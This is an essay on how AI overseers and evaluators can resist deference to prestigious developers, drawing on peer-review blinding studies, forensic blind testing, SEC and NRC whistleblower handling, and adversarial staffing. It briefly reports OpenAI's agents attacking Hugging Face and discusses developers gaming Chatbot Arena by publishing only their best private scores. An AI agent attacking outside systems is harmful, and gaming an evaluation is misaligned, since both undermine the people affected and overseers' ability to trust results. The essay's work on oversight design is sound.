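Officials who read an evaluator's report can also defer too much to prestige. If the developer has redacted the evidence, officials have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and a well-known evaluator may get more trust than its access justifies. Officials with legal powers can seek the redacted evidence themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full findings. That would let someone outside the company check the reasoning while keeping its secrets from competitors.

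### Checking a famous claim from outside

Evaluators can independently test some claims about a released model. When METR found Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 inadequate in May, it could rely instead on its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

The tests were probably the stronger evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it. But both gave METR a reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion regardless of the company's reputation.

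This is closer to third-party verification than a review based on a company's own report. Other evaluators could also test the released model to see whether they agreed.

Public evidence is much less useful for questions about what happens inside a company. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Unreleased models' scores made a lasting acceleration look much more likely, but METR could see those scores only because Anthropic shared them.

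The claim in the employee's letter about the log files would be even harder to check from outside. An outside evaluator could test the released model and find that it did worse than the safety report claimed, but there might be several innocent explanations. METR's six staff at Anthropic might be able to open the logs and see which version the company had tested. If the logs confirmed the employee's account, Anthropic couldn't veto METR's conclusion, though it might redact some of the evidence.

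## Would hiding the developer's name help?

An evaluator with access to a developer's logs could check the employee's letter, but someone first has to decide that it is worth checking. Blind review is a way to keep the developer's prestige out of that decision. One staff member removes the names from the letter and keeps the original. Another judges the redacted version and records a verdict before learning which developer it concerns. A supervisor can then see whether the verdict changed afterwards and ask why.

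In 2023, reviewers for a computer science conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, scored each paper without the authors' names, then saw the names and could change their scores. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, analysed 451 of the reviews. Reviewers changed 7.1% of the scores, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions. The reviewers knew in advance that someone would study their changes, which may have restrained them. An agency could also tell its staff that it will study any changes they make after learning the developer's name.

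### The same papers with and without names

The strongest direct test of hiding names is in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). The researchers randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two equal groups and showed only one group the authors' names and employers. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

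Reviewers who could see the names were more favourable to papers from prestigious authors. The estimates below adjust for each paper's quality, as judged by the reviewers who couldn't see the names. The last column shows how each effect would change a 30% chance of a favourable review.

| Who wrote the paper | Odds of a favourable review, multiplied by | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author | 1.63 | 41% |
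| Someone at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% |
| Someone at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. When marking the papers that interested them, reviewers who could see names chose 22% fewer than those who couldn't, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Reviewers who admired a company were therefore more likely to review its papers, which may explain part of the effect.

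The estimates could also be too high because the reviewers who couldn't see names often disagreed with one another, which made their scores a noisy measure of quality. If researchers at top companies do write better papers, adjusting for those scores removes only part of that difference, and the rest looks like favouritism. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated conferences without any bias and found that under plausible conditions this kind of test could report bias at least half the time, instead of the intended 5%. They didn't claim that the reviewers in the 2017 experiment were unbiased.

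Several later studies found smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate research abstracts, and varied only the author's university and country. Any average effect was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. But this was a survey, and the ratings didn't affect whether anyone's paper was accepted.

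Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR hides authors' names, but many authors post their papers online first, where a reviewer can find them. Papers by reputable authors got better ratings whether or not reviewers could have found their names, perhaps because the papers were better. When reviewers could have found the names, the advantage of the most reputable authors grew by at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and this increase was concentrated among borderline papers.

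Earlier evidence from the same conference is similar. ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) found that scores fell for the most prestigious third of authors. Acceptance decisions didn't change significantly, probably because many of these authors' papers were good enough to get in anyway.

Some recent studies have found larger effects. A randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* found that authors from richer or more English-speaking countries did much better than others when reviewers knew who they were, and about as well as others when reviewers didn't (*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, 2023). When Huber and colleagues put a Nobel laureate's name on a paper, reviewers rejected it much less often. The effect seems to depend on how famous the name is and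 how much room the evidence leaves for opinion.

This suggests that hiding names would matter most when an overseer receives a tip that is neither obviously strong nor obviously weak. The closest match to triage comes from the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which funds young scientists and began hiding applicants' names and institutions, but only in the short first-stage proposals. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compared the four years before the change with the four years after, and found less bias towards prestigious institutions after it. Other things may have changed over those eight years, but the result suggests that an agency could benefit even if it hid names only at the start.

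### Evidence first, suspect later

Forensic scientists have a problem closer to an overseer's, because they judge whether evidence supports an accusation. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

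Some laboratories now use sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the print from the crime scene and record its features before they see the suspect's print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because it had wrongly matched the fingerprints of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had played a role. Examiners who had seen Mayfield's print started to find its features in the unclear print from the bombings.

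*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a newer version of the method that covers all the information in a case. Examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

An overseer that can't hide a developer's name could still have its staff read the developer's logs and write down what they find before hearing the developer's explanation. The Wells Fargo examiners instead accepted an executive's account of the complaints without testing it. The European AI Office's preference for starting with a dialogue creates a similar risk.

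Laboratories also test their staff without telling them. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a quality team separate from the laboratories invents cases, with made-up suspects and known answers, and sends them in through the police like any other evidence. A toxicologist might receive a blood sample from a fictional drunk driver. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

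An agency could use the same method to measure reputational deference. Its quality team could write pairs of mock tips that are identical except for the company, give each version to different officials, and see which ones they pursue. Just as Houston's team had to keep its invented fingerprints out of the state and national databases, the agency would have to stop each mock tip before anyone contacted the company. It could therefore test triage and assignment, but not the inquiry itself.

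The Houston results also show why an agency should count inconclusive answers as well as outright mistakes. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found that examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly excluded a bullet or cartridge case. But the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. Many of these answers were reasonable, because the team had deliberately made some items hard to judge. But an official could also avoid outright mistakes by closing every difficult tip as inconclusive.

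### What an AI overseer could blind

Much of the material that AI overseers handle looks the same whoever the developer is, but some of it is impossible to disguise.

| Material | Can the overseer hide the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | Mostly | Staff can replace the names of the model and the company |
| Answers to dangerous-capability tests | Mostly | Graders need the question, the answer and the marking standard, but not the developer |
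| First reading of a tip | Often | A clerk can rewrite it |
| Safety frameworks | Rarely | Developers publish them, and each has its own vocabulary |
| Site inspections | No | Inspectors know whose building they are in |
| Incidents already in the news | No | Everyone knows which company it was |

An evaluator could mix transcripts and test answers from several developers and give them to graders in random order. Graders should still know anything that affects the right answer, such as whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards for the test.

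Evaluators should hide names from AI graders too, since descriptions of the author can affect their scores. Zhao and colleagues also gave 600 ICLR papers to five recent AI models, changing only the description of the author. Four of the five rated a paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was described as "well known in the field" than when the author was described as little known. Evaluators need to remove the name from filenames and instructions to the grader as well as from the text.

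An agency can sometimes hide the developer's name when it asks a single question about a safety framework, even though it can't disguise the whole framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's office could have copied out OpenAI's rule on cybersecurity safeguards, removed the company's name, and asked lawyers who hadn't followed the dispute whether the rule also required long-range autonomy. Their answers would have shown how an ordinary reader understood the words, though they wouldn't have settled what OpenAI's staff meant.

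### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is the best-known blind comparison of AI models. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, with more credit for beating a strong opponent.

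Hiding the names from voters didn't stop large developers from gaining an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Such data can help a developer train its models to win votes on the site without making them better at much else.

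Private testing raises scores because every score includes some luck. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and each measurement is typically off by about 15 points in either direction. A developer who submits the model once will get 1,200 on average, while one who submits ten identical copies and publishes the highest score will get about 1,223.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its best result. The operators also denied favouring large developers and argued that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues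 found no private models from academic laboratories, which suggests that some developers didn't know they could submit them. Many of the team worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the site, so they had an interest in the criticism, but their objection to choosing the best of many scores is still valid.

An evaluator that uses blind grading therefore also needs to control which results reach the graders. It should fix the model version and the number of attempts in advance, and ask for every result. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model they submit before release is identical to the one they will release. It removes the model from the rankings if the two differ. This policy addresses almost the same problem as the employee's letter about the log files, though it still relies on the developer's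 word.

### Rewriting a tip without the names

The letter about the log files can show how an agency might blind a tip. In this invented version, the sender worked at a famous developer, which published its safety report on 12 May. A clerk who won't judge the tip stores the original and writes a blinded copy.

| In the letter | In the blind version |
|---|---|
| The names of the developer and the model | "The company" and "the model" |
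| Three years on the developer's evaluation team | The sender had direct access to test records |
| Tests on 3 April and a report on 12 May | Tests 39 days before the report |
| The names of 14 log files | The sender identifies 14 log files by name |
| "Everyone here knows the report is misleading" | The sender believes that colleagues agree, but names none |

The clerk changes the dates because anyone could look up which developer published a report on 12 May. The clerk also removes the sender's job title, since an official might trust a senior researcher too much or a junior one too little. A second clerk compares the edited version with the original to make sure no allegation has been lost.

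Two assessors then read the blind version separately and give it two scores from 0 to 3, one for how specific it is and one for how easily the agency could check it. This letter earns a 3 for specificity because the sender identifies the false claim, the dates and the files. It also earns a 3 for ease of checking, since the logs should record which version of the model the staff tested. A tip that only accused the company of cutting corners on safety would score 0 on both.

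The assessors also write down the easiest useful check and what result would count against the sender. Here they would recommend requesting the 14 logs. If the logs show the released version, the allegation is probably wrong. Finally, they estimate how much more likely such a letter would be if the allegation were true than if it were false, and guess which developer it concerns. The agency uses these guesses to measure how often its blinding fails.

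Another official learns the developer's name only at this stage and looks at its record. That official combines the assessors' figure with a starting estimate based on past checks of the developer. The official can change the assessors' figure but has to record a reason. A good reason would be that several earlier letters about the same developer cited forged files. The developer's excellent reputation wouldn't justify a change, because the starting estimate already includes it.

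Removing identifying details takes time. When the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, tested blind review of grant applications, staff needed two to eight hours to redact each application and another two to four hours to check the result (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*). A tip is usually much shorter than a grant application, but the SEC's attorneys have only about 24 minutes for each reading. An agency with that many tips could blind only some of them, perhaps those with at least one checkable claim. It should also skip redaction when a tip describes an immediate danger.

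### Leaks, context and missing access

Even careful editing doesn't always hide who a document is about. In the same experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of the reviews of edited applications. Hiding a developer's name from AI overseers would probably be harder, because there are only a few leading developers. A tip that mentions an enormous training run rules out nearly every other company, and an experienced grader may recognise a model from its writing style.

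Sometimes a detail that would reveal the name is also part of the evidence. For example, Markopolos's argument about the missing options makes no sense unless the reader knows the size of Madoff's fund.

Leaks weaken blind review but don't make it useless. In 56% of the reviews that Shah analysed from the theoretical computer science conference, the reviewer had no idea who had written the paper, even though authors were free to post their papers online.

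*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes that critics of blinding in forensic science have long argued that context makes decisions more accurate. They are sometimes right. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* found that participants assessing deaths from a single gunshot wound relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. An autopsy often can't show who fired the gun, so the circumstances may be the better evidence. Likewise, if a tip contains little that anyone can check, the developer's history should count for more.

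Many crime laboratories give examiners only the information relevant to their task. An assessor doesn't need a developer's history to decide whether a letter contains a checkable claim, but an investigator weighing the developer's explanation should know if it gave a false one last year. The procedure for tips keeps both kinds of information and controls when each person sees it.

Names may also be less informative than reviewers think. In a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that ratings predicted later publication about equally well whether or not reviewers saw the authors' names. Showing the names didn't improve reliability or accuracy enough to justify the risk of favouritism, although some inequities remained when they were hidden.

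Hiding the developer's name wouldn't give evaluators evidence that the developer refuses to share, such as its logs. It might at least make the missing evidence obvious, because evaluators who can't rely on the developer's reputation would have to ask for proof.

Blinding also stops working once investigators contact the company. It might have helped with the warnings about Madoff that the SEC dropped at triage, but the staff who decided not to write to his supposed trading partners knew whom they were investigating.

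## Would compulsory escalation keep warnings alive?

The SEC lawyers who drafted a letter to Madoff's supposed trading partners were free not to send it. A rule could have taken that choice away from them, whatever they thought of him. "Mandatory escalation" is a loose name for such rules, because it can mean any of four duties:

- Reporting: a company must tell the overseer when something goes wrong.
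- Escalation: an official must pass a warning to a more senior or more expert colleague for a decision.
- Outside checking: an official must check the company's account with a third party.
- Written reasons: whoever closes a warning must record their name and why they closed it.

The duty to report applies to companies, and the other three to overseers. An agency can adopt any of these duties without the rest, and they would have had very different effects in the Madoff and Stanford cases.

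| Duty | Madoff | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | No use, since he wouldn't have reported himself | No use, for the same reason |
| Escalation | Might have saved the tips that triage dropped | Had already happened, and failed |
| Outside checking | Would very probably have exposed him | Harder, because the bank's records were in Antigua |
| Written reasons | Might have stopped staff from ignoring outside replies | Might have worked if someone outside the office had read them |

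Escalation would have helped Madoff's victims less than one might expect. The head of one SEC office passed Markopolos's 2005 complaint to the head of another, but the staff who received it didn't believe it. According to International Business Times' *SEC told to fully probe complaints to bust fraud*, two of the three people who discounted it were relatively senior, but none had investigated a Ponzi scheme. A rule that sends warnings to senior people is therefore weaker than one that sends them to people who understand the subject.

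A duty to check with outside parties would have been far more useful, provided it also required acting on the answers. Nobody at the SEC followed up on the two outside replies suggesting that Madoff's trades might not exist. An assistant director set aside the reply that showed no activity. If that person had been required to explain in writing why the reply didn't matter, the weakness of the decision would have been much harder to miss.

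In Stanford's case, the enforcement lawyers could have given honest written reasons for declining to act, such as the need for foreign records and the years the case would take. Writing those reasons down would have helped only if whoever read them had the power to overrule the lawyers and didn't share the office's wish for quick cases.

### What the inspector general asked the SEC to change

In September 2009, the SEC Office of Inspector General, headed by Kotz, issued 37 recommendations for the SEC's examiners and 21 for its enforcement division. It recommended that the examinations office vet every tip within 30 days of receiving it and begin any resulting examination within 60. A senior official with no connection to the examination would review its plan. Examiners would have to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party and finish with a closing report.

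Kotz had described drafts of several of the proposals to senators. Under these drafts, the SEC would record who decided whether to act on each tip, and why. Before enforcement staff dropped a tip, someone experienced in its subject would have to review it. Staff would also interview the sources of credible complaints in depth. Examiners would have to get outside verification whenever there were specific allegations of fraud.

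The deadlines would have shortened the long delays in the Madoff case, but the same examiners would probably still have looked for front-running. The independent review of the plan addresses that problem more directly, because a fresh reader might have noticed that the plan didn't address the complaint, which was about options trades that didn't seem to exist.

The examinations office agreed to all 37 recommendations, and the enforcement division agreed to all 21. Compliance Week reported that the division had already begun carrying out many of them and that Kotz planned a follow-up audit. He also asked the division for a written plan within 45 days, naming a responsible official and dates for each change, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Kotz Lays Down the Law to SEC in Wake of Madoff Failure* (2009).

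Agreeing was easy for the SEC, since hardly anyone there could have defended the old procedures in public that month. The clearest sign of later action is the central tip system, in which at least two attorneys now evaluate each tip. It is less clear whether examiners always go to an outside party when someone alleges fraud. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the SEC's checks on its own supervision in fiscal 2024 were generally sound, but that the enforcement division didn't always use specific, measurable standards. That finding covers supervision as a whole, so it doesn't show whether staff follow the 2009 recommendations, though it suggests the division could have trouble proving that they do.

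### How the nuclear regulator handles a warning

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material, has a much more developed system. It calls a warning an allegation, meaning a claim of something improper or inadequate that nobody has yet confirmed. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Any employee can receive an allegation, or recognise one in the news or on social media. The employee writes it down and should send it to an allegation coordinator within five days. No allegation is too weak to enter the system.
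2. The coordinator gives it a number and tracks it until closure. Except in an emergency, staff generally don't investigate it or mention it to the company until a review board has met.
3. The board normally meets within 30 days. A senior manager chairs it, and when the allegation involves deliberate wrongdoing, an investigator and a lawyer should attend. The board assesses the danger, assigns the work and records the basis for its decisions.
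4. The agency writes to the person who raised the concern, normally within 30 days, and restates the concern in its own words. If the case drags on, it should send an update at least every 180 days.
5. Staff inspect the site, review the technical evidence or ask the company to investigate. They generally don't ask the company if the allegation is against its senior managers, or if asking would reveal the source.
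6. Staff write a conclusion on each concern, a manager approves it, and the agency sends it to the person. If the person objects, the board meets again.

In the example of the two letters, the ban on early contact would have prevented the friendly phone call that closed the file on the famous developer. The restated concern lets the sender correct a misunderstanding, whereas people who write to the SEC often hear nothing. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, board members generally don't use the sender's name, though they know the company's, and the goal is to finish simple cases within six months.

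The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, many of them containing several concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, over five years staff confirmed an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. Companies reported 48% of the 2024 concerns about deliberate wrongdoing themselves. So the NRC puts many of the companies' own reports through the same process as warnings from outsiders, and it must reach a written conclusion in both cases.

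The share of concerns that NRC staff confirm is a poor measure of how many true ones they miss. An adviser inside the NRC assesses each regional office every two years, but the most instructive audit covers one warning that the agency closed and later had to reopen.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former security manager at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty and waking one another to answer radio checks. He said the managers of Exelon, which owned the plant, knew. He suggested putting cameras in the towers and in the staging area, where guards waited between patrols. He also asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

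A review board met two days after the regional office received the letter. At a second meeting, the board decided to send the concerns to Exelon without naming the writer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that sending them broke the agency's rules, because two of the three concerns were about Exelon's management. The NRC's letter to Exelon also left out the suggestion about the staging area.

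Exelon's investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards but never visited the staging area. They reported that they couldn't confirm the concerns. NRC staff phoned the plant to ask how radio checks worked, did nothing else to verify Exelon's findings, and closed the case in August. The next month, a television station showed the NRC a video of inattentive guards in the staging area. A guard had filmed ten of his colleagues on four occasions, and Exelon had interviewed nobody from their team.

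Trust in the company played some part. An NRC branch chief told the inspector general's staff that he didn't question a company's integrity unless he had a reason to, and that he had seen the same procedures work at another Exelon plant. An engineer admitted that he may have taken the letter less seriously because its author's earlier complaints had come to nothing. Some of this was a reasonable use of track records. But the letter said that earlier inquiries had failed because guards were afraid to talk, so their lack of findings was weak evidence against its claims.

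An NRC inspector also said that the agency lacked the staff to check companies' answers routinely. That explanation is less convincing at Peach Bottom, where an NRC team began a security inspection on the day the agency wrote to Exelon. The team didn't look into the letter's claims.

The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) was milder. It concluded that staff had followed the process for two of the three concerns, and that more information might not have changed the result. A senior official from the same regional office oversaw the review, but the second conclusion was reasonable, because guards from the team in the video denied knowing of any inattentive colleagues even when NRC inspectors interviewed them later. More interviews would probably have failed too, and the NRC needed to watch or film the guards.

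The watchdog group POGO said a company has an inherent conflict of interest when it investigates its own management's failures. The NRC still asks companies to do this in many cases because they have quick access to the site and its records. Under its current rules, staff should verify parts of the company's answer in some other way, but follow-up questions to the company count, so the 2007 phone call might be enough. Peach Bottom needed a check with outsiders, and the NRC's duty to make one is much weaker than its strict duties to escalate and to give reasons.

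### Deadlines for AI developers, and for nobody else

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Neither state appears to have set a deadline for officials to investigate those reports.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to check them against outside evidence or tell the sender what it concluded. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Annual reports can reveal trends, but they don't require anyone to decide on a particular warning. European law comes closer to the NRC's system because national authorities must follow up and reply, but that duty doesn't bind the AI Office.

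A short deadline also helps only if the developer notices an incident and accepts that it counts as one. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. The employee's letter about the log files would probably fall outside both deadlines, because a misleading safety report is not an incident in the usual sense. The response to that kind of warning depends on what the overseer is required to do.

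### Flooding, defensive escalation and box-ticking

A review board is practical for the NRC because the agency receives a few hundred allegations a year. Even so, one of its four regions held about 350 board meetings in 2007. If three SEC officials met for half an hour on each tip the agency received in fiscal 2025, the meetings would take up the working hours of about 45 full-time staff, more than the office that sorts the tips had in 2024.

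Compulsory escalation can also make officials too cautious. An official who gets into trouble only for closing a warning that later proves true will pass nearly everything upward. Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips about prestigious companies. A hundred are detailed and each have a 17% chance of being right, while the other 900 are vague and each have a 2% chance.

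| | Escalate everything | Check detailed tips first, then escalate discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside records requested | 0 | 100, at a cost of $500,000 |
| Files that reach a senior official | 1,000 | About 18 |
| Real breaches among those files | About 35 | About 14 |
| Share of files that are right | 3.5% | About 77% |

The second column assumes, as before, that an outside record shows a discrepancy in 80% of cases with a breach and 5% of cases without one. A senior official who gets 18 files can study each one, but an official who gets 1,000 will soon learn that almost all are false alarms and may start judging them by the company's name, which is the habit the rule was supposed to break.

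Checking first misses about 21 of the 35 breaches, most of them in vague tips. An agency could recover a few by asking senders for more detail or by checking a random sample of the tips it drops. But the official with 1,000 files would probably miss many of these breaches too.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. At Peach Bottom, the NRC held its meetings on time, wrote to the company, reviewed the answer and filed a closing memo, but the guards were still asleep or distracted. Deadlines can encourage box-ticking if an agency judges its staff by how fast they close cases, because accepting the company's explanation is usually the quickest way to close one. A deadline for requesting an outside record carries less of this risk, because an official can't meet it by accepting the company's explanation.

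### Triggers that ignore the company's name

An agency could avoid most of the flood by letting only certain facts trigger a duty. Each should be one that a clerk can confirm without forming an opinion of the company. The table gives five possible triggers, with time limits that an agency would have to adjust to its workload.

| If | The overseer must | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
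| A warning identifies a record or test that could settle it | Request the evidence within 10 working days, from an outside holder if there is one | The 2003 complaint about Madoff's options |
| A warning accuses senior managers, or the people who would answer it | Check it without relying on the company's own inquiry | Peach Bottom |
| Two apparently independent warnings make the same claim | Give both files to one expert | The two complaints about Madoff in October 2005 |
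| Outside evidence contradicts the company, or the company withholds evidence | Pass the case to a senior official and an expert, who decide within 30 days | The reply that showed no activity in Madoff's account |
| Staff raise a suspicion again after a colleague has declined to pursue it | Have someone from another office review the written reasons | Stanford |

Under these triggers, officials could still use a company's track record to decide which cases deserve a full investigation, but they couldn't let its reputation replace the first check. However, an official could avoid the first trigger by deciding that a famous company's accuser hadn't really identified a record, so the person who applies it should ideally read a copy of the warning without the names.

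The employee's letter shows how the first trigger might work at an agency that can demand records. The letter lists 14 log files that should show which version of the model the developer tested. A clerk records this on the first day, and the 10 working days begin. An official may still phone the developer and hear that the employee misunderstood, but can't close the case on that basis.

If the agency asked for just those 14 files, the developer might guess who had sent the letter, so the agency demands the logs of every test in the safety report. The developer controls those logs, so the official also looks for a copy the developer couldn't easily have altered. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company may have records of when the tests ran. An embedded evaluator with suitable access, if there is one, could copy the logs directly from the developer's systems.

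The official then needs to know whether the released model is the one that was tested. One way to check is to compare the two models' hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different string. If the logs recorded the hash of the model in each test, the comparison would take minutes. If they didn't, an expert would have to work out the version from dates and file names, which is slower and less certain.

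If the logs match the released model, the official closes the case, signs the reasons and sends them to the employee, who may know of a mistake in the check. If the logs show an earlier version, or the developer refuses to produce them, the case goes to a senior official and an expert under the fourth trigger. If the developer has refused, someone must then decide whether to enforce the demand. A refusal doesn't prove the charge, since the developer may have a legal objection.

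Overseers without legal powers, such as private evaluators, would have to stop if the developer refused to cooperate, but they could still record the claim as unverified instead of cleared. The next official to receive a warning about that developer would then see that the earlier claim was unresolved, and wouldn't mistake the file for a clean record.

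## Would staff assigned to disagree do better?

A rule can force an official to check a famous developer's account, but an official who expects to find nothing may check it badly, as NRC staff did at Peach Bottom. Adversarial staffing is meant to solve this by giving some staff the job of showing that the company's account is wrong, and an incentive to do so. The table includes some milder arrangements with a similar purpose.

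| Arrangement | How it could counter deference | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A second team tries to prove the first team wrong | The second team gets credit for finding what the first team took on trust | More expert time, and friction between colleagues |
| A devil's advocate argues against the group's view | Someone has to make the case against the company before the group decides | Little money, but colleagues may discount an argument they know is a role |
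| The agency hires specialists from the trade | They can judge the evidence themselves, so they need the company's reputation less | High salaries, and possible loyalty to former colleagues |
| Examiners rotate between companies | They move on before they grow attached to one | Each newcomer has to learn how the company works |
| Outsiders profit from finding fault | The reward makes it worth accusing an admired company | Exaggerated claims, and officials who distrust the motive |

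Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer some evidence that a second team can help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complicated bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team probably did better because it had less need to please clients, so the study is better evidence about financial incentives than about prestige.

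A second team also needs somebody who has to act on its findings, which the SEC's examiners lacked in the Stanford case.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Early experiments suggested that devil's advocates were useful. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk later summarized the research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, a technique that sets opposing plans against each other. Groups performed better with either technique than when they relied on experts without built-in conflict. An examiner who accepts a developer's explanation is also relying on an expert whom no one is challenging, so even someone assigned to disagree might be an improvement.

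Sincere opponents seem to work better than assigned ones. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first kind privately agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed, but didn't know what the third believed. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

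Even advocates who believed in their assigned position, and whose groups knew they did, did worse than people who dissented without being told to. Being assigned the role apparently weakens the argument.

Nemeth and her colleagues describe an earlier study in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. An agency that appointed one could therefore end up trusting an admired developer more than before.

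The role may still help people who already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey asked three-person groups to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups started with different preferences, and some had a devil's advocate. Groups with both were less inclined to persist with a losing choice.

These researchers studied group decisions in general, not accusations against companies. Real disagreement isn't always useful either. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles about managers who disagree over strategy, describes the previous four decades of findings as inconsistent.

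If sincerity matters, an agency should look for people who already doubt the company. In the Madoff case, the SEC's Boston staff believed Markopolos, but the agency gave his complaint to New York staff who didn't. An agency that uses blind review could ask several assessors how convincing a tip is, then put the most convinced one on the inquiry. That person will sometimes be wrong, because with enough assessors somebody will believe almost any tip. So they should get to choose which records the agency requests, but they shouldn't decide alone whether the company is guilty.

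### Examiners who worked inside the banks

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve commissioned David Beim, a finance professor, to write a confidential report on how it supervised banks. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), he described a culture of groupthink in which examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that watered them down. Beim wrote that a number of people believed "supervisors paid excessive deference to banks" and had therefore pursued problems less forcefully.

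Prestige doesn't seem to have been the main cause of what the report called "deference". Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report as saying that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed a "non-confrontational style" would help. An examiner posted to an obscure bank would have had the same reason to be polite. One supervisor told Beim that the problem was regulatory capture. Like the Wells Fargo examiners, these people gave their opinions after a disaster.

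Embedded evaluators at AI developers are in a similar position, since they need the staff around them to answer questions. They also need a way to report what they find. At the New York Fed, a sincere dissenter's finding could be weakened before anyone outside the team saw it. An overseer could prevent this by letting dissenters file their conclusions unedited, under their own names, alongside the majority's.

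Rotating examiners could weaken the friendships that make them reluctant to confront a company. It would do less to counter the effect of prestige, because a new examiner has read the same admiring articles and may be even more impressed. Madoff, for example, dazzled junior examiners within weeks.

Hiring from the industry helps more directly with the expertise gap, but it takes time. The New York Fed's bank supervision group planned to grow by about 18% in 2009 and 2010, with almost all the hiring in 2009. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) says that many of the new staff brought valuable industry experience but could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective". Someone who has just left an AI lab may know exactly where its safety tests are weak and still be inclined to believe former colleagues.

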